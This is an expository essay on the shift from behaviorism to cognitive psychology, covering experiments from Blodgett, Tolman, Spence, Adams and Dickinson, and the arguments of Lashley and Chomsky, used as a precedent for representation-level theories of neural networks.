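# The shift from behaviorism to cognitive psychology as a precedent for theories of what neural networks represent

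## What did behaviorists and their critics disagree about?

Behaviorists were psychologists who took observable behavior as the subject of their science and declined to base it on reports of conscious experience. Behaviorism was strongest in the United States from the 1910s to the 1950s. From about 1955, many experimental psychologists turned to cognitive psychology, which explains behavior by internal states and processes such as memory, attention and knowledge of the surroundings. Historians usually call this change the cognitive revolution. Some AI researchers now think their field needs a similar change. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026), for example, compares today's practice of judging AI systems by their outputs to the restrictions behaviorists placed on psychology. Judging this comparison requires knowing what those restrictions were, and they differed from one behaviorist to another.

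A rat in a maze illustrates most of the terms. Each day, an experimenter puts a hungry rat at one end of a maze with dead ends and a box of food at the other end. At first the rat enters many dead ends, but after enough days it runs straight to the food. The sights and smells at a junction are *stimuli*, and the rat's turn left or right is a *response*. The food is a *reinforcement*, a consequence that makes the response it follows more likely. *Stimulus-response theory* is the family of theories that explain behavior by learned connections between stimuli and responses. In this account, the sights and smells at the third junction come to evoke a left turn because left turns there led to food.

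A *representation* is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. If the rat has stored the food box's location and uses that memory to choose its turns, it has a representation of the location. The wear on the rat's paws carries information about how far it has run, but the wear is not a representation because the rat does not use it to navigate.

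### Four kinds of behaviorism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides behaviorism, in its fullest sense, into three claims. The first is that psychology is the science of behavior, not of an inner mind. The second is that psychologists can explain behavior without ultimately referring to mental events, because the sources of behavior are in the environment. The third is that psychologists should remove any mental terms from their theories or translate them into behavioral ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead lists characteristics of behaviorism, only some of which may apply to any one behaviorist. This looser description fits the history better.

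Of the behaviorists, John B. Watson came closest to excluding the mind from psychology. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913), he said psychology should aim to predict and control behavior, and proposed to write it without words such as "consciousness," "mind" and "imagery." He objected to the evidence psychologists used. They trained people to report on their own sensations, and when a finding failed to repeat, they could blame the observer's training, whereas a chemist would have blamed the apparatus. Watson doubted that any psychologist could define "sensation" in terms that three differently trained colleagues would accept.

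Watson illustrated the alternative with an experiment on vision. The experimenter feeds an animal at one colored light and punishes it at another until it reliably goes to the first. A psychologist of the older school would then ask whether the animal sees two colors or two shades of gray. Watson asked whether it was responding to a difference in wavelength or a difference in intensity, which further trials can settle.

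Even Watson had a view about what happens between stimulus and response. He suggested that thinking is itself behavior, consisting of faint movements of the speech muscles ("motor habits in the larynx") that nobody could yet measure. He accepted that this meant the brain initiates no reflective processes of its own.

Clark Hull, at Yale, filled the gap with numbers. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, set out his system as it stood in November 1949. Its central quantity is reaction potential, the strength of an animal's tendency to make a given response to a given stimulus. In simplified notation:

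E = D × V × K × J × H

Here E is reaction potential and D is drive, which in a hungry animal rises with the hours since its last meal, peaks at about 59 hours and then declines. V grows with the intensity of the stimulus and K with the weight of the food. J shrinks as the delay before the food gets longer. H is habit strength, which depends on the number N of reinforced trials:

H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

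where a is a constant. With a set at 0.03 for illustration, ten reinforced runs bring H to about 0.5 and twenty bring it to about 0.75. Because the factors multiply, a well-trained rat with almost no drive will hardly run. The animal responds only if E at that moment exceeds a threshold, and if two incompatible responses both exceed it, the animal makes the stronger one.

Hull did theorize about the inside of the animal, since nobody can see a habit strength. In a 1930 paper he even tried to explain knowledge in terms of habit, starting from an organism that responds in its own characteristic way to each phase of a regular sequence of events. But the quantities in his 1949 equation are all magnitudes, which the experimenter infers from things that can be counted, timed or weighed, and none of them describes the maze. The habit strength H for a left turn at the third junction measures how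 firmly the rat has acquired that habit, not where the food is. Crump (2021), in the textbook chapter *Behaviorism*, judges that the theory failed as a general account of behavior but led other psychologists to adopt mathematical modeling.

B. F. Skinner's position is the one people most often misunderstand. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953, Chapter 3), he wrote that the objection to inner states is "not that they do not exist, but that they ..." to a functional analysis, by which he meant an account of how behavior depends on outside conditions. *About Behaviorism* (1974) begins with twenty common beliefs about behaviorism that Skinner considered mistaken, and the first is that it ignores consciousness, feelings and states of mind.

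The reasoning relies on a chain of causes. A child goes without food, feels hungry and therefore eats. If going without food always produces hunger, and hunger always produces eating, then anyone who knows the child has gone without food can predict the eating without mentioning hunger. Anyone who wants to bring about the eating has to start by withholding food anyway. Skinner presented this argument as the case for *methodological behaviorism*, whose followers mostly accepted that mental events exist but left them out of the science. He thought their position left questions open, including whether feelings contribute nothing at all, but his own 1953 remark depends on the same chain.

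Konigsberg instead says that Skinner, in the 1953 book, rejects private events because nobody else can observe them. The difference matters for neural networks because a better instrument would resolve the objection that inner states are hidden, but not the objection that they are superfluous. The second objection fails only if the outside conditions do not determine the inner state, or if the investigator does not know what those conditions were.

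Skinner's approach also differed somewhat from stimulus-response theory. He studied actions, such as a rat pressing a lever, that an animal produces without any obvious stimulus, and asked how reinforcement changes their rate. In one of his records, reproduced in Crump, a rat pressed the lever four times in roughly the first two hours, getting food each time, and then about a hundred times in the next half hour. Skinner described this change and looked for laws that govern such changes, but he did not propose a mechanism.

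Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, is the hardest of the four to place, because he used the words that Watson had banned. In a 1932 passage that Crump quotes, he wrote that behavior "reeks of purpose and of cognition". But he defined both terms by what an observer can see. A rat's running has a purpose in the sense that it is a way of getting to food. His example of cognition was an experiment in which rats in a circular maze learned to take the shorter way to the food and, when the experimenter moved the food to the other side, learned to go the other way. He used "cognitive" to describe that selective pattern, not to imply anything about the rat's inner life.

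In 1948 Tolman published an article on the *cognitive map*, his term for learned knowledge of an environment's layout. Many textbooks present it as his break with behaviorism, and Crump also sees a turn toward internal processes. Delmore (2025) disagrees in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*. Tolman hardly mentioned cognitive maps afterward, continued to develop his theory of expectancies, and called his concepts "merely an aid to thinking". This is good evidence that he did not believe he had left behaviorism, but weaker evidence about what he meant by a map in 1948, when he also wrote that something like a map of the environment forms in the rat's brain.

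### What the critics added

Little of the disagreement was about data. Tolman wrote of the maze experiments that "all students agree as to the facts". Cognitive psychologists still presented stimuli and recorded responses, often with methods that behaviorists had developed. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology*, Baars (1986) defines their outlook as the belief that psychologists study behavior to infer unobservable things that explain it, such as memory, attention and meaning.

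Behaviorists and their critics did not divide neatly over whether a theory could include things that cannot be observed. In *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, Suppes (1975) points out that the mathematical learning theories of the late 1950s, including his own, already did. Researchers routinely used the data to estimate how many stimuli were involved in an experiment, but could not identify them. According to Suppes, psychologists came to think these theories had too little internal structure to explain memory or how people understand and produce language.

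The critics' central claim was that the same stimulus and the same training history can lead to different behavior, depending on what the organism represents. Suppose two rats have run the same corridors equally often for the same food, and both now reach the food box without a mistake. One has learned a single route, which Tolman called a narrow or strip map. The other has learned roughly where the box lies in relation to the start, which he called a comprehensive map. If the experimenter blocks the usual corridor, only the second rat can choose a sensible detour, even though both rats have the same record of trials, turns and rewards.

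A behaviorist could fairly reply that the two rats must differ somewhere in their inheritance or earlier lives, and that a complete history would include the difference. So the critics had to show, more specifically, that a history written as stimuli, responses and reinforcements leaves out information an investigator needs to predict the behavior, and that describing what the animal represents supplies it. Experiments on latent learning seemed to provide such cases. Rats explored a maze without food and showed what they had learned only once food appeared.

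An older objection to representations was that somebody has to read them. If a rat has a map in its head, a little creature inside must be consulting it, and that creature needs a map of its own, and so on. Baars reports that behaviorists often used this regress to ridicule the idea of representations. Computers weakened the objection a good deal, because a program can store a table of distances and use it to choose a route, and an engineer can trace every step without finding a reader inside the machine.

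That is partly why the change drew in people from outside psychology. The psychologist George Miller later dated its symbolic beginning to September 11, 1956, when he spoke at a symposium on information theory at MIT. Konigsberg recounts that the linguist Noam Chomsky and two pioneers of artificial intelligence, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, were on the same program. Neuroscientists, anthropologists and philosophers also contributed to the change.

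The change within psychology was mostly quiet. Baars puts the decisive years between 1955 and 1965 and finds only one major public controversy, over Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book on language. Experimenters said "memory" before they dared to say "mental representation". The field did not all move in the same direction, since clinical psychologists were moving toward behaviorism in the same decade.

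### Neural networks and two kinds of theory

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. The *input* might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The network passes it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, which becomes part of the input to units in the next layer. The activations of the last layer are the *output*, perhaps a score for each thing the photograph might show. A procedure called *training* sets the weights. It compares the output with the desired one, calculates which small changes to the weights would have reduced the error and makes those changes, often repeating this for many millions of examples. After training, the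 weights normally stay fixed, while the activations vary with each input.

An *input-output theory* of a neural network relates its training and inputs to its outputs without describing what its internal states represent. A *representation-level theory* explains the outputs by what the internal states represent and how the network uses those states.

Suppose a network trained on trips through one town takes a starting corner and a destination and produces a list of turns. An input-output theory of this network might consist of a curve for how its accuracy rises with the number of training trips and a rule that accuracy drops as a new trip becomes less like the training trips. It could also include internal quantities, such as the number of units or the average size of the weights, and would then resemble Hull's theory, which has internal magnitudes but no map. A representation-level theory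 might be that activations in a middle layer encode the positions of the start and destination on the street plan, and that later layers compute the turns from those positions.

The two theories may predict equally well on trips much like the training trips, but they make different predictions about unfamiliar ones. If the network works from positions on a street plan, it should often find its way between corners that never appeared together in training, and altering the activations for the destination should change the route to match. If it has only memorized routes, neither should happen. Konigsberg illustrates the general point with an extreme case, in which a system that reasons its way to an answer produces the same outputs as one that looks the answer up in a table.

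Input-output theories can still be useful. Crump offers YouTube as a modern success for the behaviorist program. The company used records of what people had watched to predict what would keep them watching, without a theory of how viewers' minds work. By 2017 people were watching a billion hours a day, ten times as much as in 2012. Some of that rise may reflect a larger audience, but Watson would have recognized the method and approved of the aim. Skinner's argument also looks stronger for networks than it did for rats, since engineers can in principle keep a full record of everything a network was trained on. They can also read and change every activation, which nobody could do with a rat's brain.

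The blocked corridor and the unfamiliar trip both test *novel generalization*, which is appropriate behavior in a situation unlike those the system was trained in. Cognitive psychologists came to believe they could not explain such behavior well without representations. Does their experience give us reason to expect representation-level theories of neural networks to succeed where input-output theories fail?

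## Which animal experiments were hard for stimulus-response theory?

Stimulus-response theory can explain why a rat that finds food at the end of a maze every day makes fewer mistakes each day. The experiments that were hard for the theory changed something after training. Experimenters put food in a box that had been empty, closed the usual route, offered a new pair of objects to choose from, or made the food unpleasant. Then they watched what the animal did before it could learn anything new.

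### Learning a maze without food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, at Berkeley, ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six junctions. One group found food in the end box from the first day, a second group from the third day, and a third group from the seventh. Until the last two groups found food in the maze, they ate later in their home cages. As long as the end box was empty, these rats kept entering dead ends and hardly improved. On the days just after they first found food there, their errors dropped steeply.

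Tolman and Charles Honzik published a similar experiment in 1930, using a maze with fourteen junctions. One group of rats always found food, one never did, and one found it only from the eleventh day on. According to Lumen Learning's online textbook lesson *Other Types of Learning*, the late-fed rats were as accurate as the always-fed rats by day 12. Ormrod (2008), another textbook author, reports that they then did better than the always-fed rats. Critics of behaviorism pointed to this *latent learning*.

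The result is hard to explain with the simplest stimulus-response theory, in which each reinforced run strengthens the correct turns a little. That theory predicts that rats first fed in the maze on day 11 would improve as slowly as the always-fed rats did in their first week. Tolman concluded that reinforcement affects performance rather than learning. In his view, the rats had learned the layout while the box was empty, and the food gave them a reason to use what they knew.

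But runs that ended in an empty box could still have been reinforced, because the experimenter then lifted the rat out and took it home. If rats find that even slightly rewarding, the correct turns gained strength from the first day, and gained more than the wrong turns because dead ends delay the exit.

Hull's 1949 equation then easily produces latent learning, because habit strength (H) grows slowly while K, the factor for the amount of food, can change sharply from one run to the next. Suppose, using made-up values, that K is 0.2 when the only reward is leaving the maze and 0.8 when the rat has found food. With the same learning curve as before, the eleventh run raises H only from 0.50 to 0.53, but K quadruples, so reaction potential more than quadruples. The gap between the reaction potentials for the right turn and the wrong turn grows by a similar factor, so chance fluctuations send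 the rat into a dead end less often.

In reply, some theorists also suggested that rats tire of dead ends they have already explored and get more practice on the true path than in any one dead end.

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran a second experiment, at the University of Iowa, that is harder for stimulus-response theory to explain. Spence was himself a follower of Hull and perhaps the most prominent stimulus-response theorist of animal learning, according to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024). The two used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Before each day's runs, they let the rats eat and drink their fill. The rats still ran, because after every run the experimenters put them in a cage with other rats. For seven days, each rat made two runs to the left and two to the right. Then Spence and Lippitt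 made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite.

Here the small reward of company cannot explain the choice, because each arm had led to company fourteen times and the two turns should therefore have had the same habit strength. Hunger multiplies the strength of both, so something has to link hunger to the left arm in particular, even though the rats were not hungry when they learned what was there.

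Hull had a device that could provide the link. He called it the *fractional anticipatory goal response*. UTEP's *Clark Hull*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, explains how it would guide a rat through an ordinary maze:

1. The rat eats in the end box, which involves chewing and salivating. The sights of the maze become linked to these movements.
2. After a number of runs, the sights along the way start to evoke a fraction of the eating response. The rat chews or salivates a little before it reaches the food.
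3. These small movements produce sensations in the rat's muscles and tendons.
4. The sensations are stimuli too, and they evoke the next bit of running or turning.
5. That movement brings the next part of the maze into view, which evokes more faint chewing, and the cycle repeats until the rat reaches the box.

Every step in the chain is a stimulus or a response, and none requires the rat to believe anything. But the chain functions partly like an expectation, because the rat starts reacting to the food before reaching it.

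A stimulus-response theorist can extend the idea to the Y-shaped maze. If a well-fed rat makes slight chewing movements when it sees or smells the food in the left arm, the left turn becomes linked to the sensations of chewing. Hunger and chewing have occurred together throughout the rat's life, so when the rat is hungry at the fork, it begins to chew faintly, and the sensations make it more likely to turn left. In the same way, thirst makes it lick faintly, and the sensations of licking make it more likely to turn right.

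This explanation is possible, but the theorist has to assume the movements it depends on. It also fits Tolman and Honzik's maze less well, because the faint chewing in UTEP's version takes a number of runs to develop, whereas the late-fed rats improved after finding food once. A defender could say that the first junction evokes some chewing right away because all the alleys look alike, but then the dead ends should evoke it too.

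Textbooks usually skip these replies. *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. Among the errors Jensen found were the claims that latent learning proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioral theories could not explain the experiments, and that the cognitive map is therefore the only explanation. Jensen also faults some textbooks for describing Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought learning required reinforcement.

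Lumen Learning still presents the experiment as a defeat for "strict behaviorists." It also says the newly fed rats raced through the maze on day 11, but with one run a day, they would not have found the food until the end of that run.

Some behaviorists' theories already allowed for latent learning. Edwin Guthrie, for example, held that a stimulus and a response become connected just by occurring together, with no need for reward. Latent learning is evidence against a narrower theory, in which animals learn only through reward and show what they have learned immediately. It does not show whether the animal has learned a layout or a set of responses.

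### New routes to the food

Tolman wanted evidence that a rat learns where the food is and not merely which way to turn. He enjoyed the dispute with stimulus-response theorists. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of the controversy, includes a former student's memory of a lecture in which Tolman called his opponents' view the "SOB" theory, after putting an O for "organism" between the S and the R and changing the R to a B for "behavior."

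In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish published an experiment that seemed to provide evidence for cognitive maps. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) reviews the study and the attempts to repeat it. A rat crossed a round table, continued straight through a high-walled alley and then followed an open path that turned left, right and right again to the food. After five complete runs, the experimenters blocked the alley and attached 18 new paths that radiated from the table.

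Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 36 percent took path 6, which none of them had run before and which led almost exactly to where the food box had been. Another 17 percent took path 1, the second most popular choice, which pointed toward the food's side of the room. Only 9.5 percent took one of the two paths beside the old alley, as a rat with a habit of running that way should have done.

The only light in the room was a 5-watt lamp near the food, so the rats may have run toward the lamp. On the last stretch of the training route the rats faced the lamp, but a rat on path 6 saw it about 50 degrees to one side. Tolman and his colleagues argued that if the rats were following the lamp despite this difference, many should also have chosen paths 5 and 7, but few did.

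George Gentry, W. L. Brown and S. J. Kaplan noticed in 1947 that the same pattern is hard to explain if the rats were using a map. The paths looked identical and were only 10 degrees apart, so a rat using a map should sometimes have taken a path next to path 6 by mistake. Either the rats had a remarkably accurate sense of direction or they chose path 6 so often partly by chance.

Luck became a more plausible explanation when Gentry's group repeated the experiment and no rat took path 6. Instead, 37.5 percent took one of the two paths beside the old alley. Neither moving the lamp nor using a brighter bulb produced any short cuts. Tolman's group had suggested that the rats that missed the short cut needed more training, so Gentry's group gave some rats nine extra runs, but still none took path 6. Herbert Birch and S. J. Korn also failed to repeat the result in 1958, though their experiment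 was small. Seven of their 12 rats chose a path, and none of those seven chose path 5, 6 or 7.

These mazes gave no record of errors, so the rats may not have learned the original route properly. Gentry, Brown and H. Lee therefore trained 80 rats in a maze with eight junctions until they averaged 0.35 errors per run. When the experimenters closed the usual route, 52.5 percent of the rats took one of the two paths nearest to it, although both led away from the food. Five percent took the most direct path to the food.

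Two later studies did get results somewhat like Tolman's, but both results may have explanations that do not involve a map. In 1967, H. F. Young and colleagues sealed their maze so that rats could not see the room. The rats still preferred paths on the food's side, but the training route had two right turns and only one left turn. When the experimenters added a second left turn, the preference disappeared.

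Wilson and Wilson tested people in a virtual copy of the maze in 2018, with 20 people in each condition. When there was a light at the goal, path 6 was the most popular choice, with four people taking it. When the lighting was even, one person took path 6 and seven took a path beside the old alley.

Kim concludes that the evidence from this maze favors stimulus-response theory over maps, and for this maze that seems right. The best-known demonstration that rats take short cuts is therefore poor evidence that they do. It is weaker evidence about rats in general, because five runs may be too few to learn a room and a rat in a sealed maze cannot see the room. Kim also notes that research with other methods has made the cognitive map close to common sense in experimental psychology. In 2020, for example, Harten and colleagues reported that bats fly home along straight routes they have never taken,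 although the bats might be using a landmark that nobody has noticed.

Ritchie gave his rats an easier task. He trained 50 of them to find food in a T-shaped maze, at the left end for some and the right end for others. He then rotated the start of the maze to the opposite side of the room, where the rats faced a set of new paths. A rat that had learned only to turn left would now go to the wrong side. Of the 42 rats that ran a path to its end, most went toward the correct side of the room, but not to the exact spot where the food had been.

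Tolman concluded from this that the rats had a broad but imprecise map. The result is evidence against the idea that they had learned to turn their bodies a certain way, but it leaves open another stimulus-response explanation, that they had learned to run toward whatever they could see on the food's side of the room. Those sights were still there after the rotation, so a rat running toward them would also tend to reach the right side and miss the exact spot.

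### Choosing the larger of two objects

Other critics of stimulus-response theory argued that animals learn relations between stimuli. In experiments published in 1918, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler trained chickens and chimpanzees to choose the lighter of two shades of gray. He then paired the shade they had learned to choose with an even lighter one. An animal that had learned to choose a particular gray should have chosen it again, but Köhler's animals tended to choose the new shade, as if they had learned to take the lighter one. Psychologists call this *transposition* and also found it with size. An animal trained to choose the larger of two squares often chooses the larger one in a new pair.

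Spence showed in 1937 that an animal could do this without grasping any relation. Imagine squares numbered by size, each larger than the last by the same proportion. The animal finds food at size 4 and nothing at size 3. The rewards build up a tendency to approach size 4 and, more weakly, squares of similar size. The failures build up a tendency to avoid size 3 and squares of similar size. A square's attractiveness is the tendency to approach it minus the tendency to avoid it.

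Suppose both tendencies follow bell-shaped curves with a width (standard deviation) of 1.5. Let the approach curve have a height of 10 and the avoidance curve a height of 6. The net strength at size x is then

net(x) = 10·e^(−(x−4)²/4.5) − 6·e^(−(x−3)²/4.5)

| Size | Approach | Avoidance | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.8 | −0.7 |
| 3 (no food) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 (food) | 10.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
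| 5 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Given sizes 4 and 5, the animal picks 5, although it has only found food at 4. Its tendency to approach 5 is weaker than its tendency to approach 4, but so is its tendency to avoid 5, which is farther from the size it has learned to avoid. So the animal seems to choose "the larger one." Given sizes 5 and 6, however, it picks the smaller one, 5. From size 8 upward both tendencies are close to zero, and the animal should choose roughly at random.

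The numbers in the table are only an illustration, and Spence used a different curve. *Experimental Investigation of the Relation of Language to Transposition Behavior* (Kuenne, 1946) explains his curve with Spence's example of an animal that finds food at a square of 160 square centimeters and none at a square of 100. Spence's theory predicts that the animal will choose the larger square when the new pair is 256 and 160, or 100 and 62, but that transposition will fail for pairs farther from the original.

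Test pairs far from the training pair therefore matter most. If an animal has learned "take the larger one" and can apply that rule to any two squares, distance should make no difference. Kuenne reviewed four studies of size, two with rats and two with chimpanzees, in which the test pair lay one to five steps from the training pair. In all four, the animals chose by the relation well above chance when the pair was near, but fell toward chance as the distance grew. In a study of brightness in rats, choices by the relation declined over three steps and then leveled off or rose.

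On the whole this supports Spence over a simple relational theory, but imperfectly. Gradients like those in the table also predict an intermediate range where animals reliably reverse their choice, whereas Kuenne mainly reports a drift toward chance. As she points out, gradients probably differ between individuals in unknown ways, so the theory cannot predict exactly what each animal will do at each distance. If some animals reverse their choice while others still follow the relation, the group may appear to be guessing.

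*Transposition in pigeons* (Lazareva, Wasserman and Young, 2005) reported a pattern of choices that neither Spence's theory nor the existing relational theories could predict. The pigeons learned to choose between circles of different sizes, and each bird trained on one, two or four pairs. One group with four pairs always found food at the smaller circle. Size 3 had been the larger circle in its pair and had never earned food, while size 4 had been the smaller in its pair and always had. When these birds chose between 3 and 4, the history of each circle favored 4, but the relation "smaller" favored 3. Across such tests, birds chose by the relation more often if they had trained on more pairs, and also when the two test circles differed greatly in size. So pigeons may learn something about relations, but how much they learn seems to depend on how varied their training was.

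Kuenne suspected that children differ from other animals once they can use words to guide their choices. A child who thinks "always in the smaller one" can apply those words to a pair whose sizes are far from the training pair's as easily as to a pair whose sizes are close.

### Food that has become unpleasant

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, at Cambridge, published a more direct test of what a trained animal knows about its food. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. Then, with no lever available, they made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, so that the rats came to dislike it. Finally they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food. Rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that now disliked the free food. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome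 devaluation*.

The absence of food in the last step is essential. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) recounts that stimulus-response theorists liked to compare learned connections to a telephone switchboard. Food may strengthen such a connection, but the connection contains no information about the food, so making the rat ill should leave the connection between the lever and pressing as strong as before. If the lever had still delivered food, each unpleasant pellet could have weakened that connection and taught the rats to stop. Without pellets, this could not happen, so the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

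Hull's anticipatory response could also explain this result. The lever might evoke faint chewing, which illness has turned into faint disgust, and the disgust might stop the rat from pressing. But the rats had eaten both foods during training, and the effect depended on which food the lever had produced. So the hidden response has to be specific to that food and tied to pressing that lever, which makes it hard to distinguish from an expectation of the food.

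Stimulus-response theory does describe some behavior correctly. Adams later found that rats given much longer training could keep pressing for a food they now disliked. Long training can apparently turn an action that depends on its expected result into a habit. Other conditions matter too, so the number of presses alone does not determine whether the action becomes habitual. Practice on a fixed route is a good way to form a habit, which may also help explain why extra runs did not produce more short cuts in the radiating maze.

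### Which new situations separate the theories?

A new situation helps decide between the theories only if they predict different behavior in it. The choice between sizes 4 and 5 is new to the animal, but a relational theory and Spence's theory both predict that it will take the larger square. Similarly, stimulus-response theory and a theory of learned layouts both predict that an animal will take a new short cut toward a visible lamp. An animal that succeeds in these tests may have learned a relation or a layout, or it may be doing what worked in the most similar situation it has met.

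Testing animals on pairs further from the training pair helps, as long as someone has worked out beforehand what the stimulus-response theory predicts for those pairs. If the theory predicts failure or random choice on a far pair and the animal succeeds, that is good evidence that it learned the relation. Failure is less conclusive, because it counts against a relational rule that applies to any pair, but the animal may have one that works only over a limited range.

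A test does not have to look new to separate the theories. In the devaluation experiment, the lever was the same but the value of the food had changed. The old connection still favored pressing, while knowledge of what pressing produces favored stopping. The experimenters tested the rats before any new reinforcement could change the response.

The same reasoning applies to the network that plans trips through a town. It might find a route between two corners that never appeared together in training, but if both corners are next to the ends of a familiar trip, it could succeed by repeating that trip with a small adjustment. Closing a street in the middle of the familiar trip would be a better test, as long as the nearest training trips all lead into the closure and the street plan still has a way around it.

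## What did language add, and do language models change the verdict?

Language became the hardest case for stimulus-response theory because people in conversation produce two or three words a second, often in an order nobody has used before. A rat in a maze, by contrast, makes only a handful of turns, and an experimenter can list them all.

### Why one word does not simply trigger the next

The simplest stimulus-response theory of a sequence is a chain like the one Hull proposed for the rat that starts chewing before it reaches the food. In this theory, someone typing "the" feels a finger strike T, and that feeling triggers the stroke for H.

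Karl Lashley, a neuropsychologist who had worked with Watson as a young man, argued against this theory in *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951). One of his arguments was that a musician's fingers can make 16 strokes a second, which leaves about 60 milliseconds for each, while people need more than 100 milliseconds to react to a touch. As *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* summarizes the point, the gaps between movements in typing or playing an instrument are often too short for feedback from one movement to trigger the next.

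Lashley also had evidence against a version of the chain theory that leaves out sensations, in which the brain's command for one movement directly triggers the command for the next. Saying "tire" takes roughly the same tongue and jaw movements as saying "right," but in reverse order. If each movement triggered the one that usually follows it, a speaker could not reliably produce both words.

Slips of the tongue are even better evidence. Someone who says "our queer old dean" instead of "our dear old queen" has used the opening sound of "queen" two words too early. In a chain, "queen" becomes available only once "old" has triggered it, so the speaker must have prepared the later word before saying the earlier one. The displaced "d" also lands where the opening sound of "queen" should have been. The speaker apparently had the right sounds and the right places for them, but matched them wrongly.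 Typists who write "bokk" for "book" make a related mistake, since they correctly double a letter but choose the wrong one.

Lashley proposed that the brain activates several elements of a sentence at once and that a separate pattern, which he called a schema, puts them in order. *Parallel Models of Serial Behaviour* (1995) argues that later research, especially on language, supports him, and describes computer models based on his idea. In one common type of model, every letter of a word is active from the start, with earlier letters more active. The model produces the most active letter, suppresses it and moves on to the next most active. If a random fluctuation makes a later letter the most active, that letter comes out early, as in a human slip. Researchers also followed Lashley's suggestion that typing errors could reveal how skilled performance works, and Grudin (1983) compared the mistakes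 of beginners and experts in *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*.

Because Lashley took his examples from people, his argument had less influence on research with animals. Psychologists later tested animals on something similar by showing them seven pictures at once and rewarding them only for touching all seven in the correct order, which a guesser would manage once in 5,040 attempts. The pictures stay in view and change places between trials, so touching one does not reveal the next. Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught rhesus monkeys several seven-picture lists.

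These results show that speakers, typists and perhaps monkeys prepare or store more than the next step, but not that anyone follows a grammar.

### Chomsky's review of Skinner

Skinner began working on language in 1934, after the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead challenged him to explain the sentence "No black scorpion is falling upon this table." No scorpion was there to act as a stimulus. Palmer (2006) tells this story in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, which defends the resulting book, *Verbal Behavior* (1957). The book sorts utterances by the conditions that produce them. A *mand*, such as "Pass the salt," depends on what the speaker lacks. A *tact*, such as "fox," depends on an object or event. Skinner took his concepts from experiments on animals and left out his own experiments on speech because he had none on most of the book's topics.

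The linguist Noam Chomsky responded with 33 pages of criticism in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). The review makes three separate arguments: one about Skinner's vocabulary, one about how people produce and understand sentences, and one about how children learn to do so.

Most of the review is about the vocabulary. In a laboratory, the experimenter can identify a stimulus before the animal responds, for example by switching on a light. Skinner said that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the person might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Hanging too low" instead. For each remark, we can name a property of the painting as the stimulus, but only after hearing the remark, so the theory can accommodate anything the person says without predicting it.

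The term "reinforcement" has a similar problem. Skinner defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens behavior, so his law that reinforcers strengthen behavior is true by definition. This does little harm in a laboratory, where everyone can see the food pellet. But Skinner also said that writers are reinforced by readers they will never meet, including some who read them centuries later. Chomsky concluded that in such cases "X is reinforced by Y" means only that X wants or likes Y.

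Chomsky argued that Skinner's claims about speech are mostly false if his terms keep their laboratory meanings. Skinner treated a proper name, for instance, as a response controlled by the person it names, but people do not become more likely to say a friend's full name when the friend is standing in front of them. If the terms have looser meanings, Chomsky argued, the claims may be true, but they add nothing to what people could already express with ordinary words like "want" and "refer to".

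A behaviorist can repair part of this. In 1950 the psychologist Paul Meehl showed how to keep the law of reinforcement from being circular. An experimenter first finds that food strengthens one response, such as pressing a lever, and then predicts that it will strengthen a different one. A psychologist could test praise this way, by checking whether praise that gets a child to name colors more often also gets the child to name animals more often, but could not run such a test on the admiration of future readers.

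The argument about mechanism starts with people's ability to understand sentences they have never seen before, such as many of those in a newspaper. Skinner could say that responses to familiar sentences generalize to similar ones, as Spence's animals approached squares similar in size to the one that had earned food. But nobody had said what makes two sentences similar, whereas Spence could measure the difference in size between two squares.

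Skinner treated a sentence as a set of key words, mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives, arranged in a grammatical frame. Chomsky offered two sentences with the same frame, "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "Marking papers can be a nuisance." With "is" or "are" in place of "can be," struggling *artists are* a nuisance but *marking* papers *is* one. English speakers get this right because they treat the two opening phrases as having different structures, which the frame does not show. Chomsky proposed that every speaker has internalized a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language roughly as axioms generate theorems, and that people recognize a new sentence because their grammar generates it. Researchers later disagreed about whether such rules exist in the brain or only describe what speakers can do.

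This was a strong argument against the theories of the time, but Chomsky said only that no *simple* kind of similarity connects new sentences to familiar ones. He did not rule out a complicated kind that a learner might acquire from experience.

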